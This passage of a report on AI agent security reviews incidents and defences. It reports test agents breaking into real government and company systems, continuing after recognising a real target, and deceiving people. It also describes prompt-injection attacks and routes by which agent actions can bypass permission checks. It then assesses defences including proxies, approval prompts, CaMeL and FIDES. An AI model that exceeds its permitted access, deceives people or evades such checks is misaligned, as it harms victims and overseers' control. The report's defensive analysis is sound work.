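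OpenAI's count is even vaguer. The company has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, after reviewing "billions" of training and evaluation runs. If each organisation corresponded to one bad run, the rate would be below one in ten million. But several runs may have affected the same organisation, and OpenAI was still working through about 50 petabytes of data when Kwon testified.

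Undetected incidents would raise the estimate further. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in its first week had not detected the intrusions, and Irregular told Google about the May breaches only in late July. Most of these cases came to light because a laboratory had kept full transcripts and later read them, which a small company running an agent may not do. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, says that the company searched "hundreds of millions of transcripts" for breaches of Australian government sites and found none. This is useful evidence of uneventful runs, but it covers only one class of victim and depends on how well the search could recognise a breach.

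First accounts can also be wrong. OpenAI said in an email on 10 September that there was no evidence the model had accessed credentials on the Medicare server, but said in a statement at the end of the month that the model had retrieved credentials, among other things. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, described the agents' dealings with three other Australian sites as "entirely normal", but OpenAI reported in its statement that there were failed attempts to bypass access controls at one of them and that an exposed access key was used at another.

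Developers mostly report incidents voluntarily, which makes the sample harder to interpret. A developer that searches its records thoroughly and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that doesn't search. Google confirmed the Gemini incidents only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. OpenAI has been working on a framework for reporting such incidents, but Fortune (2026) reported in September that some safety researchers doubt a voluntary one is enough. Australia is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

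Several of the cases also share a cause. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that incidents at two laboratories did not establish an industry pattern. By late September, incidents at Google and Meta were also known, but some of each company's incidents happened at Irregular, and OpenAI says that the related cases at other laboratories came from the same testing environment as its own. These cases amount to one failure of isolation that several models encountered, so they should count roughly once in estimating how often test environments leak. They are stronger evidence about how models behave, since systems from different developers all attacked real targets when they had the chance.

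Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public products would have blocked what its models did, and OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have caught the Medicare breach and called in a person. Both claims are plausible, but they come from the companies concerned. The incidents cannot test either claim, because the classifiers and monitoring were off or did not yet exist. The incidents are better evidence about safety training, which was in place in AISI's and Anthropic's cases and did not keep the agents within scope. They are also fair evidence about instructions, since Lemkin and Yue were using ordinary products and had stated their rules plainly.

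EchoLeak is the only case in which a filter was running and failed. A determined researcher got past that one filter in 2025, which is consistent with laboratory tests, where adaptive attacks have also bypassed filters.

### Missing controls or bad behaviour

Many people who work in security see little in these incidents that is specific to AI. The test network should have been closed, the development agent should not have had access to the live database, and the bug sorter should not have been able to run commands. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, attributes the Google case to human error. Anthropic describes its incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", since its models accepted the statements in their prompt as true. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations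 and admits that it was too slow to reconsider the exception as models improved.

The victims' poor defences also support this view. The models mostly got in through weak passwords, exposed credentials and pages that required no login. The Medicare portal was an ageing system, and the minister responsible has since asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected platform. Kwon, whose company's agent broke in, reasonably suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites.

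Others see a failure of the models. On this view, a missing control explains how an agent could reach a target, but it neither explains nor excuses the attack. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that the company was real. Anthropic itself says that the lengths to which Mythos 5 went to publish its package fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed about its surroundings. AISI's agent deceived people without being told to. OpenAI describes its Australian incidents as misalignment, a label that Google rejects for Gemini.

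Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, says in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) that tests should examine the methods agents use as well as whether they complete the task. A test that checked only the spending figure would have passed the Medicare agent even though it broke in to find it.

The incidents contain some evidence for each view. At Irregular, three Claude models had the same false information about their surroundings and the same unintended internet access. One continued after recognising a real target, one argued itself out of its suspicion, and the newest stopped, so the models' behaviour affected the extent of the damage. Anthropic warns that the exercises differed, so this was not a controlled comparison, and that even the newest model went further than the company would have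 liked.

In Australia, a model working on one question tried to get into the systems of two organisations. The access controls at the Institute of Health and Welfare kept it out, but it got into Services Australia. The agent made the attempt in both cases, and the strength of the access controls decided the outcome. This comparison isn't controlled either, but it bears more directly on whether a guardrail can be a security boundary, because the Institute's data stayed private even though the agent's restraint had already failed.

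The two views also lead to much the same precautions. Even if the fault lies in the models, an operator can't be sure that the next version will be free of it, and so has good reason to close the network in the meantime. AISI, which considers the behaviour new and takes it seriously, writes that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". It plans to limit what its ranges can reach and to add monitoring that can block actions as they happen.

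OpenAI made a similar change after the Medicare breach. It blocked live internet access in the research environments involved and now gives models stored copies of web pages. A model can read a stored page about medicine spending but can't use it to break into a government server. The model also can't look up anything OpenAI hasn't already saved, which matters little in training but would matter a great deal to a customer who wants an agent to read new email.

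## Permission checks on tool calls

An assistant that reads this morning's mail and answers some of it can't do that with stored web pages. Its operator has to give it tools that can do harm, but can restrict each use by putting a check between the model's proposed call and the tool. The check applies a rule written in advance, which a stranger's message can't change, though the message may change which call the model proposes.

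### One call through the check

Suppose the user asks the assistant to send a meeting agenda to Anna, a colleague. The model proposes a call to the mail tool, with Anna's address and the text. An enforced check then works like this:

1. A program outside the model intercepts the call before anything runs.
2. It establishes which agent is making the request and which user the agent is working for.
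3. It compares the tool and its arguments with a list of rules. If no rule allows the call, it refuses.
4. It obtains a credential that covers only this kind of call and soon expires.
5. It runs the call and records the request, the decision and the outcome.

*AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes an open-source program that intercepts, checks and logs tool calls from agents running on a developer's own computer. The program can allow a call, deny it or ask the user. Its decisions took 0.2 milliseconds on average, compared with about 0.6 seconds for the reviewing model StepGuard, so speed is not a reason to omit such a check.

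Permission checks have to take identities from a source the model can't write to, such as the user's login. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) tested a system in which each agent carries a signed token that states its role. One test prompt claimed to come from the chief financial officer and demanded an urgent refund. That claim may mislead a model, but it doesn't change the role in the token.

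The check has to cover the user's permissions as well as the agent's. If it tests only whether the agent may search files, a junior employee can use the agent to read any file the agent can read, which makes the agent a confused deputy. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, reports failures of this kind in agent frameworks. The usual remedy is to limit each search to files the user could open without the agent, before any results reach the model.

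Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommended that remedy in 2026 in guidance written with three AWS specialists. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, they write that "the model is never the control" and call default deny on tool calls the most critical pattern for securing agents. To apply it at scale, they suggest Cedar or Open Policy Agent, which are policy engines: programs that keep the rules separate from the application and determine whether a given user may perform a given action. According to a Cloud Security Alliance article, AWS has built Cedar into AgentCore, its service for agents, so that a customer can start by denying everything and then allow one tool at a time. Rittenhouse presents this approach as an extension of foundations that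 security teams already trust.

A narrow credential limits the damage if the rules contain a mistake. By default, an AWS agent's role gives all its operations the same permissions. A post on the AWS Security Blog explains how the agent's software can instead request temporary credentials with tighter limits, using a different set for each group of tools. The credential for the mail server then can't open the file store. The software should choose the credentials rather than the model, because the model could choose broad ones.

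### A policy for the email assistant

A short policy for the assistant might look like this:

```
# session.user comes from the login, never from the model
# the first matching rule applies

ALLOW  read_inbox    if the mailbox belongs to session.user
ALLOW  search_files  if session.user may open the folder
ALLOW  send_email    if every recipient is in company_directory
ASK    send_email    if every recipient is in company_directory
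                     or in session.user.contacts
DENY   everything else
```

| Call the model proposes | Decision |
|---|---|
| Read the user's inbox | Allowed |
| Read a colleague's inbox | Denied |
| Delete a message | Denied, because no rule mentions deletion |
| Send the contract to the stranger | Denied |
| Send the contract to the user's outside lawyer, a saved contact | The user decides |
| Send the contract to the wrong Anna in the company | Allowed |

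The policy stops the stranger's attack however well he words his message, as long as he isn't among the user's contacts. It also handles the lawyer better than a flat ban on outside recipients would, though the user has to answer a prompt.

But it allows the assistant's mistake with the two Annas. It would also allow an attack from inside the company, in which an employee who isn't allowed to see the contract emails the user the same hidden instruction and receives the file. The policy would permit this because the sender and recipient are colleagues. The operator could require approval for every attachment, but the user would face a prompt many times a day. A more selective rule would have to consider whether the recipient's address came from the user's request or from a message, which requires tracking where data came from.

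### The filtering proxy

Uppala's experiment directly compares enforced rules with instructions. It concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents discover and call tools on many services. Uppala built a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and those services. When the agent requests the list of tools, the proxy returns only those the agent's role permits. When the agent calls a tool, the proxy checks the role again.

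The test used 200 tasks designed to get an agent to use a tool from the wrong department. For example, an analytics agent might receive a refund request. Each model chose among 71 to 182 tools under three conditions. In the first, it could choose any tool and had no instructions about access. In the second, its prompt listed the permitted tools and forbade all others. In the third, the proxy removed the forbidden tools.

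| Model | No instructions | Allowlist in the prompt | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The table gives the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool. The first column (48.5% to 68.5%) covers models that were not told to avoid those tools, and the second (4.0% to 37.0%) covers models that were told in the prompt. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) incorrectly cites the first range as the rate under "prompt-only control". Uppala's abstract could lead readers to make this mistake, because it says that models chose forbidden tools at about this rate "even when explicitly instructed not to".

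Even these are hard on the models, because Uppala forced them to call a tool in every task, and the most suitable one was usually forbidden. A second experiment let them decline, and included 100 requests that the permitted tools couldn't satisfy. With only the allowlist in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool in 99% of those requests, compared with just 13% for Llama. These weren't the same adversarial tasks, so the results don't invalidate the 11.5% figure, but they suggest that forcing a choice accounts for part of it. All three models are also small and much less capable than current frontier models.

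The zeros in the last column come from the proxy, which runs a call only if the tool is on the permitted list. No forbidden tool can run, whatever the model writes. Even a model that chose tools at random would score zero, so the column does not measure the models. This makes the result useful to someone defending against an attacker, because it needs no new test when the model changes.

The guarantee comes from the second check, when the agent calls a tool. Hiding a tool only shapes what the model does. It keeps the model from planning around a tool it can't use and makes it unlikely to call that tool, but the model can still produce the tool's name, perhaps because a stranger's message contained it. *Authorizing MCP tool calls at the gateway or inside the proxy*, a post by Cerbos, which sells authorisation software, also distinguishes hiding tools from checking calls.

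A zero also doesn't mean that the agent did the right thing. With the proxy in place, Llama still called a tool for 71% of the requests that none of its tools could satisfy. The proxy also can't help if someone gives a tool the wrong label, steals the key that signs the tokens or plants a malicious tool description. An agent might also hand the job to another agent with wider permissions.

A list of permitted tools doesn't control what those tools return. Lee and Lee, of the Korea Trade Network, tested this with certificates of origin, trade documents in which some fields identify the exporter and the buyer. The agent was allowed to query the certificates but not to learn those names. Because the query tool was permitted, filtering the tool list made no difference, and protected values reached the model in all 105 cases. A rule that removed specified fields from each result reduced this to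 zero. But the rule can miss protected values, for example when they appear in free text and there is no field to remove. All seven free-text values that the test could detect reached the model.

Lee and Lee also ran nine model configurations with only an instruction to protect the names. The protected values reached the model in all 439 trials. The request tried to extract them in 219 of those trials, and they appeared in the answer in only 56. One small open-weight model accounted for 47 of those leaks, and three configurations had none. Some models can evidently withhold protected values when a request tries to extract them, but an operator who removes the field doesn't have to find out which models can.

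### What fixed rules can express

A rule about tools and recipients is easy to write down, but many of a company's other requirements for an agent are not. To gauge the size of this problem, Hong and colleagues first reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety, and found that 85% never state a requirement precisely enough to verify. Typically, the agent must refuse anything "unsafe", but the term is not defined. All the benchmarks with general, checkable rules were for agents with a narrow job.

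They then took the policies for an airline's service agent, an in-car assistant and a medical records assistant, and tried to turn each requirement into a fixed check. This worked for 93 of the 126 (74%). Most of these needed only a test of the call's arguments, such as whether a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Others needed a fixed format, a set confirmation prompt or a prewritten reply. Only five needed more elaborate checks, such as a rule that blocks all other tools until the user has logged in.

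The requirements that resisted were of four kinds:

- the agent's tone and manner
- a ban on making things up
- the order of steps in a conversation
- matters of common sense, such as whether a customer has "explicitly" asked for compensation

An operator can sometimes replace a requirement with a cruder one that is enforceable. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation", though this is not quite the rule the airline wanted.

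The share of requirements that fixed rules could express ranged from 17 of 18 for the car to 34 of 57 for medical records. The medical policy is also artificial, since language models wrote it. The 74% figure therefore suggests that many rules for narrow agents are easy to enforce, but it is less reliable as an estimate for agents in general. A coding agent that can run any command has no comparable list of requirements.

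Strict rules did not stop agents from finishing their work in this study. The next table compares agents that had the rules only in their prompt with agents whose tools also enforced them.

| Agent and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, prompt only | Tasks completed, prompt only | Tasks completed, rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
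| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Enforcement brought the violations to zero, again by design. The gains for the car and medical agents are statistically significant, while those for the airline agent could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal helps because it comes with a reason. An agent that tries to cancel the wrong ticket gets an error message and can correct itself instead of finishing with the wrong result.

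On medical tasks written to provoke violations, the agent broke a rule in 62% of runs when only the prompt restricted it. The rate rose to 78% when two general tools for sending web requests replaced its eight specific ones, so narrower tools help even without a permission check.

Some of these checks depend on arguments that the model supplies, such as the customer's ID in the airline's ticket check. That check catches an agent that has mixed up two bookings, but an attacker who knows the ticket owner's ID might get the model to enter it. To guard against attackers, the system should take the ID from the login, as Uppala's proxy does with the role.

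### Routes around the check

A permission check enforces its rules only on the actions that pass through it. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and work out which paths a check can cover from each position in the system.

| Where the check sits | Paths covered, out of 15 | What it can base a decision on |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for tool servers reached over the web | 1 | Contents of the request |
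| Gateway that carries all tool-server traffic | 3 | Contents of the request |
| Permission system inside the harness | 5 | Tool, arguments and session |
| Kernel of the operating system | 13 | File paths and network addresses |

Some further paths depend on the operator's setup, and five of these escape any check placed outside the kernel. For example, a harness can check the command that starts a background process, but not what the process does after the command has finished. An agent might also submit a job to the system's scheduler, which then runs it separately. If the email assistant can run scripts, a script could contact an outside server directly, bypassing the rule about recipients.

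A check in the kernel covers far more but has much less context. It can detect that a program opened a file, but not which tool call or user request led to it. The kernel therefore suits rules such as "no program started by this agent may read the password file", but is a poor place to decide whether Anna should receive an agenda.

Toyoda and colleagues tested part of this analysis by replaying 15 fixed actions, with no model involved, while a separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened. A harness check combined with a gateway covered all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which included writing files and opening network connections. ActPlane, a control that works in the kernel, covered seven of those eight actions but none of the tool calls, although a kernel check could in principle have covered the tool calls too. Used together, the controls would have checked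 14 of the 15 actions.

The actions belonged to only four of the 15 paths, so the rest of the analysis, including most of the claim about the five escape routes, is based on reasoning from the designs. The study counts an action as checked even if the decision was wrong. It still gives buyers good reason to ask vendors about coverage, since most of the products that Toyoda and colleagues classified sit where coverage is narrow.

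### Rules that are too broad

A check that nobody can bypass may still enforce the wrong rule. In Aravind's test of AgentWall, 13 of 14 calls got the expected decision. In the other, AgentWall refused a command to delete a temporary folder when it should have prompted the user. The default policy's rule against deleting the whole disk matched any path that began with the same character as the disk's root path, as every full path on that system does. The error was harmless because it made the program too strict. Aravind wrote both the program and the tests, so one error in 14 is weak evidence of how often such errors occur elsewhere.

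Rules that allow too much are more dangerous. In the email policy, `company_directory` may include a mailing list that forwards to outside partners, in which case the policy would allow a contract sent to that list to leave the company. Convenience also encourages overly broad rules. The Cloud Security Alliance article describes an AWS tool that reads a program and writes its access policy automatically. According to the article, AWS warns that the tool prioritises a working program over minimum permissions. Another AWS post warns that agents, left unchecked, can write code whose access policies use wildcards, which match everything.

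Lee and Lee argue that an agent may draft a policy but should never be able to put one into effect, because it would then be setting its own limits. The same danger applies to changing the lists and labels that a policy refers to. Among 90 trial edits to a policy for trade documents, six changed only the sensitivity label on a field. All six changed what the policy permitted, but a checker that compared the old and new policy text passed them.

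The email policy has this weakness too. If the assistant gets a tool for saving contacts, a stranger could send a message that gets the assistant to save his address. Under the rule for outside recipients, emails to him would then move from "deny" to "ask", even though nobody edited the policy.

### Harm from permitted actions

Even precise rules applied to every call can permit harm, because calls that are acceptable alone can do damage together. Suppose a shop's agent needs approval for refunds above $50. It could still issue ten refunds of $45, or $450 in total, without approval. A rule that keeps a running total would stop this, but someone has to think of it first. Lee and Lee name such combinations as a threat that their own design does not address, and think it is probably the most important one, because planning agents break goals into permitted steps.

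In their guidance, SANS and AWS consider the agent's overall access. They say risk concentrates when one agent can read sensitive data, receives content from outsiders and can communicate with the outside world. The email assistant does all three. Splitting those abilities between separate agents removes much of the risk, but also much of the assistant's convenience.

They assume that some harmful calls will get through, so their other measures limit the damage. They recommend backups that the agent's credentials can't reach, which would protect someone like Jason Lemkin, whose live database Replit's agent deleted. They also want a circuit breaker that suspends an agent once it crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm. A limit of 20 emails an hour would contain a runaway assistant, but it wouldn't stop a single email with the contract attached.

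### Approval by a person

When no rule settles a tool call, the policy can require a person to approve or deny it. This check is partly an enforced control, because the harness holds the call until the person answers and the model cannot bypass this step. But the quality of the decision depends on how much attention the person pays.

A person can only judge what the confirmation prompt shows. Hong and colleagues distinguish confirmation that a rule triggers from confirmation that the model initiates. A question written by the model may read "Shall I send the document to Anna?" without specifying which Anna. A prompt built from the tool call itself would show her full address and the name of the file. The approval should also cover only what the person read. In Lee and Lee's design for approving policies, each approval is tied to the exact text, works once and soon expires, so nobody can alter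 the draft afterwards and reuse the permission.

Anthropic's figure for how often users approve Claude Code's permission prompts is 97%, up from the 93% quoted earlier by Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter. The high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the prompts were probably for harmless commands that they were right to approve. In a blog post, Hyrax infers that users read plans but click through prompts, because the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. That is plausible, but people may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, which has little to do with safety. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is stronger evidence that people don't check carefully, because the command was known to be dangerous and only 13.6% of the testers refused it.

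Adding a second approver helps only modestly. If two people each independently refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, at least one of them would refuse in about 25% of cases. In practice, the rate could be lower because each might rely on the other to check.

Frequent permission prompts can also lead people to turn them off altogether. In its account of auto mode, Anthropic describes two ways users avoid constant approvals. They can run the agent in a sandbox, which takes effort to configure, or use a setting that skips all permission prompts and leaves the agent free to act.

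In practice, approval requests should be rare and limited to actions that matter. Guidance from SANS and AWS calls for human review of high-impact actions however confident the system is, and allows low-impact ones to run unattended when confidence is high. AWS also reserves human approval for actions that can't be undone. Lee and Lee propose limiting how many risky changes one approver may handle in a given period and making the rest wait, so that overload causes delays instead of careless approvals. They estimate that a central team would need one approver for every 20 to 138 participating organisations.

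By that standard, the email policy's one prompt is well placed, since the user can't recall a contract after sending it to an outsider. Someone who emails outside contacts once a week may well read the prompt, but a sales manager who emails them fifty times a day probably won't. A rule that triggers a prompt only for messages with attachments would suit the manager better.

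## Limiting what untrusted data can cause

The email assistant's permission policy would let a colleague who isn't allowed to see the contract get it by hiding an instruction in a message. The policy doesn't distinguish between sending the contract because the user asked for it and sending it because the author of a message in the inbox did. Several designs enforce that distinction without relying on a model to judge it.

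### Privileges that depend on the author

David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection". When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A company wouldn't let an outsider use its internal tools, so a model reading that outsider's email shouldn't be able to use them either.

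Under this rule, the email assistant starts with the user's full access. Once it has read the stranger's message, it can't open files or send mail from the user's account, because the stranger can't. After reading a message from the colleague, it could open only what the colleague may open, which doesn't include the contract. These limits must last as long as the message stays in the conversation, because the model reads the whole conversation before proposing each call.

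Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) build on a similar principle in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They apply this to the agent's answers too, because a link in an answer can leak data.

Applying the rule to a whole agent makes the agent much less useful. Most inboxes contain mail from strangers, so an assistant that reads the morning's messages to answer one of them would lose its sending tool before it could reply.

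### Three abilities to keep apart

A looser rule restricts only the combination of abilities that makes data theft possible. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists these as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can follow an attacker's instruction to fetch private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three stops that attack. The guidance from SANS and AWS warns about the same combination.

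Vendors have fixed many such leaks in their own products, usually by blocking the way data could leave. But Willison points out that vendors can't protect a user who connects tools from different makers in a combination that nobody has checked. A single tool can also supply all three abilities. GitHub's official tool server could read public bug reports, which anyone can write, access private code, and publish changes.

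Ways for data to leave a system are easy to overlook. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let agents email the user's own inbox without approval. Willison describes how those emails could include images from outside servers, so opening one could send data to an attacker.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens the third ability to include changing anything, so it also covers an attack that deletes the user's mail. An agent may have at most two of the three abilities in one session. If it needs all three, a person must approve its actions, or some other reliable check must take the person's place. Meta applies the rule to an email assistant much like ours:

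| What the assistant gives up | How | What the restriction leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads only mail from trusted senders | A trusted sender may forward a stranger's text |
| Private data | It runs without access to real mail or files | It can't do the job |
| Free communication | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person approves each draft | The colleague gets the contract if colleagues count as trusted |

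The first row depends on the input staying trustworthy, and it may not. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes a version of the same rule and warns that attackers may find ways to manipulate input that was once trustworthy.

An agent's abilities can also change during a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the web without access to private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. This is safe because any instruction it picked up on the web can no longer make it send anything out.

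Under either rule, an operator can't let a stranger's words appear in an email while preventing those words from determining who receives it. Doing that requires a system that tracks individual pieces of data.

### CaMeL, step by step

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an assistant between a privileged model that plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads the text but has no tools. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), from Google and ETH Zurich, develops this idea into a full system. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes it as a break from two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress" towards a robust solution.

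Suppose the user asks the assistant to email Anna a summary of the morning's messages, one of which is the stranger's request for the contract. CaMeL works like this:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but nothing from the inbox. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
messages = read_inbox(since="this morning")
summary  = reader("Summarise these messages", messages)
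anna     = find_contact("Anna")
send_email(to=anna, body=summary)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the messages in a variable that the planning model never reads.
3. The quarantined model, here called `reader`, receives the messages and returns a summary. The stranger's message may fool it, but it has no tools with which to fetch or send anything.
4. The interpreter attaches a label to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. The summary inherits the labels of the messages.
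5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments and their labels against a security policy. Anna's address comes from the user's contacts, which the operator has labelled as trusted. But the summary contains private mail that Anna may not be entitled to read. In such cases, according to TechSpot, CaMeL can block the action or ask the user to confirm it.

The program has no step that searches files or sends a second email, and the stranger's message can't add one. The colleague's hidden instruction fails for the same reason, although the permission policy would have allowed every call it required.

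### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee in two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, which means the agent's tool calls stay within a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the plan runs, but it can't add a branch. For example, when the user says "if anyone asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar", a stranger can cause a calendar entry, but not an email.

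Control-flow integrity isn't enough to protect the contract. Suppose the user says, "Reply to this message with the information the sender wants." The plan is to read the message, work out what the sender wants, search for it and send it. A stranger who asks for the contract can get it without changing the plan.

The second part of the guarantee covers this case. The interpreter enforces the policy on every tool call, and the policy can forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. The contract's label doesn't list the stranger as a reader, so the interpreter blocks the reply.

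Both parts hold however persuasive the untrusted text is and however easily it fools the quarantined model. But they depend on several assumptions:

- The planning model reads only trusted text. A malicious tool description breaks this assumption, as does a user who pastes a stranger's email into the request.
- The labels are correct to begin with, and the interpreter carries them through every computation. If a stranger can get his address saved in the user's contacts, "trusted" is the wrong label for them.
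- The policy forbids the harmful flow of data.
- Every action passes through the interpreter.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes gaps in how CaMeL carries labels. When a program branches on a secret, CaMeL relabels only the variables that change on the branch taken. An unchanged variable can also reveal the secret by showing which branch ran, but CaMeL still treats that variable as public. A second gap is in ordinary code outside the interpreter that retries failed programs. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it.

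The planning model writes the program, so these gaps are hard for a stranger to exploit while that model reads only trusted text. But they show that the guarantee depends on difficult engineering. Unlike CaMeL, the system Garby and colleagues built has a proof, with every step checked by a program, that secret inputs can't affect the public results of a run that finishes, apart from exceptions the programmer states explicitly.

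### FIDES

Microsoft's system, FIDES, also tracks labels but doesn't require a complete plan in advance. In Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, each piece of data has a label with two parts. One part states whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. Data made from several sources is trusted only if all of them are, and its permitted readers are those the sources have in common:

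readers(x and y combined) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text based on both.

FIDES can enforce two rules with these labels. The integrity rule allows an action with real consequences only if no untrusted data influenced the call. The confidentiality rule allows a message only if every recipient is a permitted reader of its contents:

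recipients ⊆ readers(contents)

The confidentiality rule can block actions the user wants. If only an email's sender and recipients may read it, a summary of ten emails from ten people may have only one permitted reader, the user, so the assistant can't send it to Anna. An operator could drop the confidentiality rule for such cases and rely on the integrity rule, reasoning that a call free of outside influence reflects what the user wants. But when the user asks for a reply containing whatever the stranger wants, the confidentiality rule keeps the contract out of the reply.

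The integrity rule would also be very restrictive if the agent had to read every tool result. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted results in variables and showing the model only the variable names. The model can pass a variable to a tool without reading it, as CaMeL does with the summary. An operator can relax the integrity rule to allow untrusted text in the body of an email while still requiring a trusted recipient. If the model opens a variable, FIDES marks the whole conversation as untrusted and blocks later calls that require trust. David C recommends this drop in privileges, but in FIDES it happens only when the model reads the text.

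Sometimes the model needs some information from a message to choose its next step. FIDES can have an isolated model answer a yes-or-no question about it, such as "Does this email ask for a meeting?" An attacker can still cause a wrong answer but can't fit an instruction into one bit, so the policy may allow the agent to act on the answer. Red Hat describes a similar approach, in which agents without privileges convert outside text into a few approved types of data, but notes that agents sometimes do worse at their tasks because this removes useful context.

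Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, a narrower property than the one Garby and colleagues prove. It means that secret data cannot flow directly into something public. An observer who sees which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn a little about the secret data. Preventing this would require blocking most public actions after the agent has read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

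### Narrower designs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They instead describe six patterns for more limited agents, including the one CaMeL uses.

| Pattern | How it works | What a stranger's message can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing, because the model doesn't read it |
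| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before any outside data arrives | Change the contents of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each message and returns, for example, only yes or no | Get that one message misclassified |
| Dual LLM | A planner handles outside text only by name, while a model without tools reads it | Corrupt the text it returns |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Corrupt the values the program uses |
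| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Not covered, because this pattern targets malicious requests from users |

An email and calendar assistant loses little usefulness under several of these patterns. The user's request usually determines which actions the assistant should take, so a plan made in advance works for most tasks. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a malicious message could still make the assistant hide sensitive information in a reply the user asked for. Even a careful user who reviews the draft might miss it.

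### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test StepGuard, pairs ordinary tasks with injected instructions in four simulated settings: a workplace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. The last column averages their results for the four settings.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
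|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 50% |

The attack counts exclude cases that, in the researchers' judgment, AgentDojo wrongly scored as successes. Hiding untrusted text in variables stopped most attacks, but only the policy checks stopped them all.

With complete protection, the agent completed about 34 percentage points fewer tasks. The paper's summary gives a more favourable figure, that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but that basic agent was under the same policy checks and completed only 42% of tasks.

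Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A real operator doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will use. The zeros therefore show that the policy works when the labels are right, but they don't measure how well someone could label a real inbox.

These zeros are still more useful against a determined attacker than StepGuard's 1.2% on the same benchmark, because rewording an attack doesn't change a label that forbids a flow of data. A filter may block far fewer attacks once someone rewords them, as the adaptive tests by Nasr and colleagues showed.

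FIDES loses fewer tasks with better models. With OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before answering, and no policy checks, it completed only 6.3% fewer tasks than the ordinary agent. With GPT-4o, the gap was 23.7 percentage points. Many of GPT-4o's failures occurred because it confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. Current models are much more capable than o1.

Later work on CaMeL supports the same conclusion. Peters-Gill and colleagues extended AgentDojo to systems of several agents and tested five models. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. A new version, multi-CaMeL, reduced this to 0.0%. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks than the unprotected system, but the loss tended to be smaller for more capable models and was modest for the strongest. But the researchers ran CaMeL without security policies, so their results cover only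 control-flow integrity.

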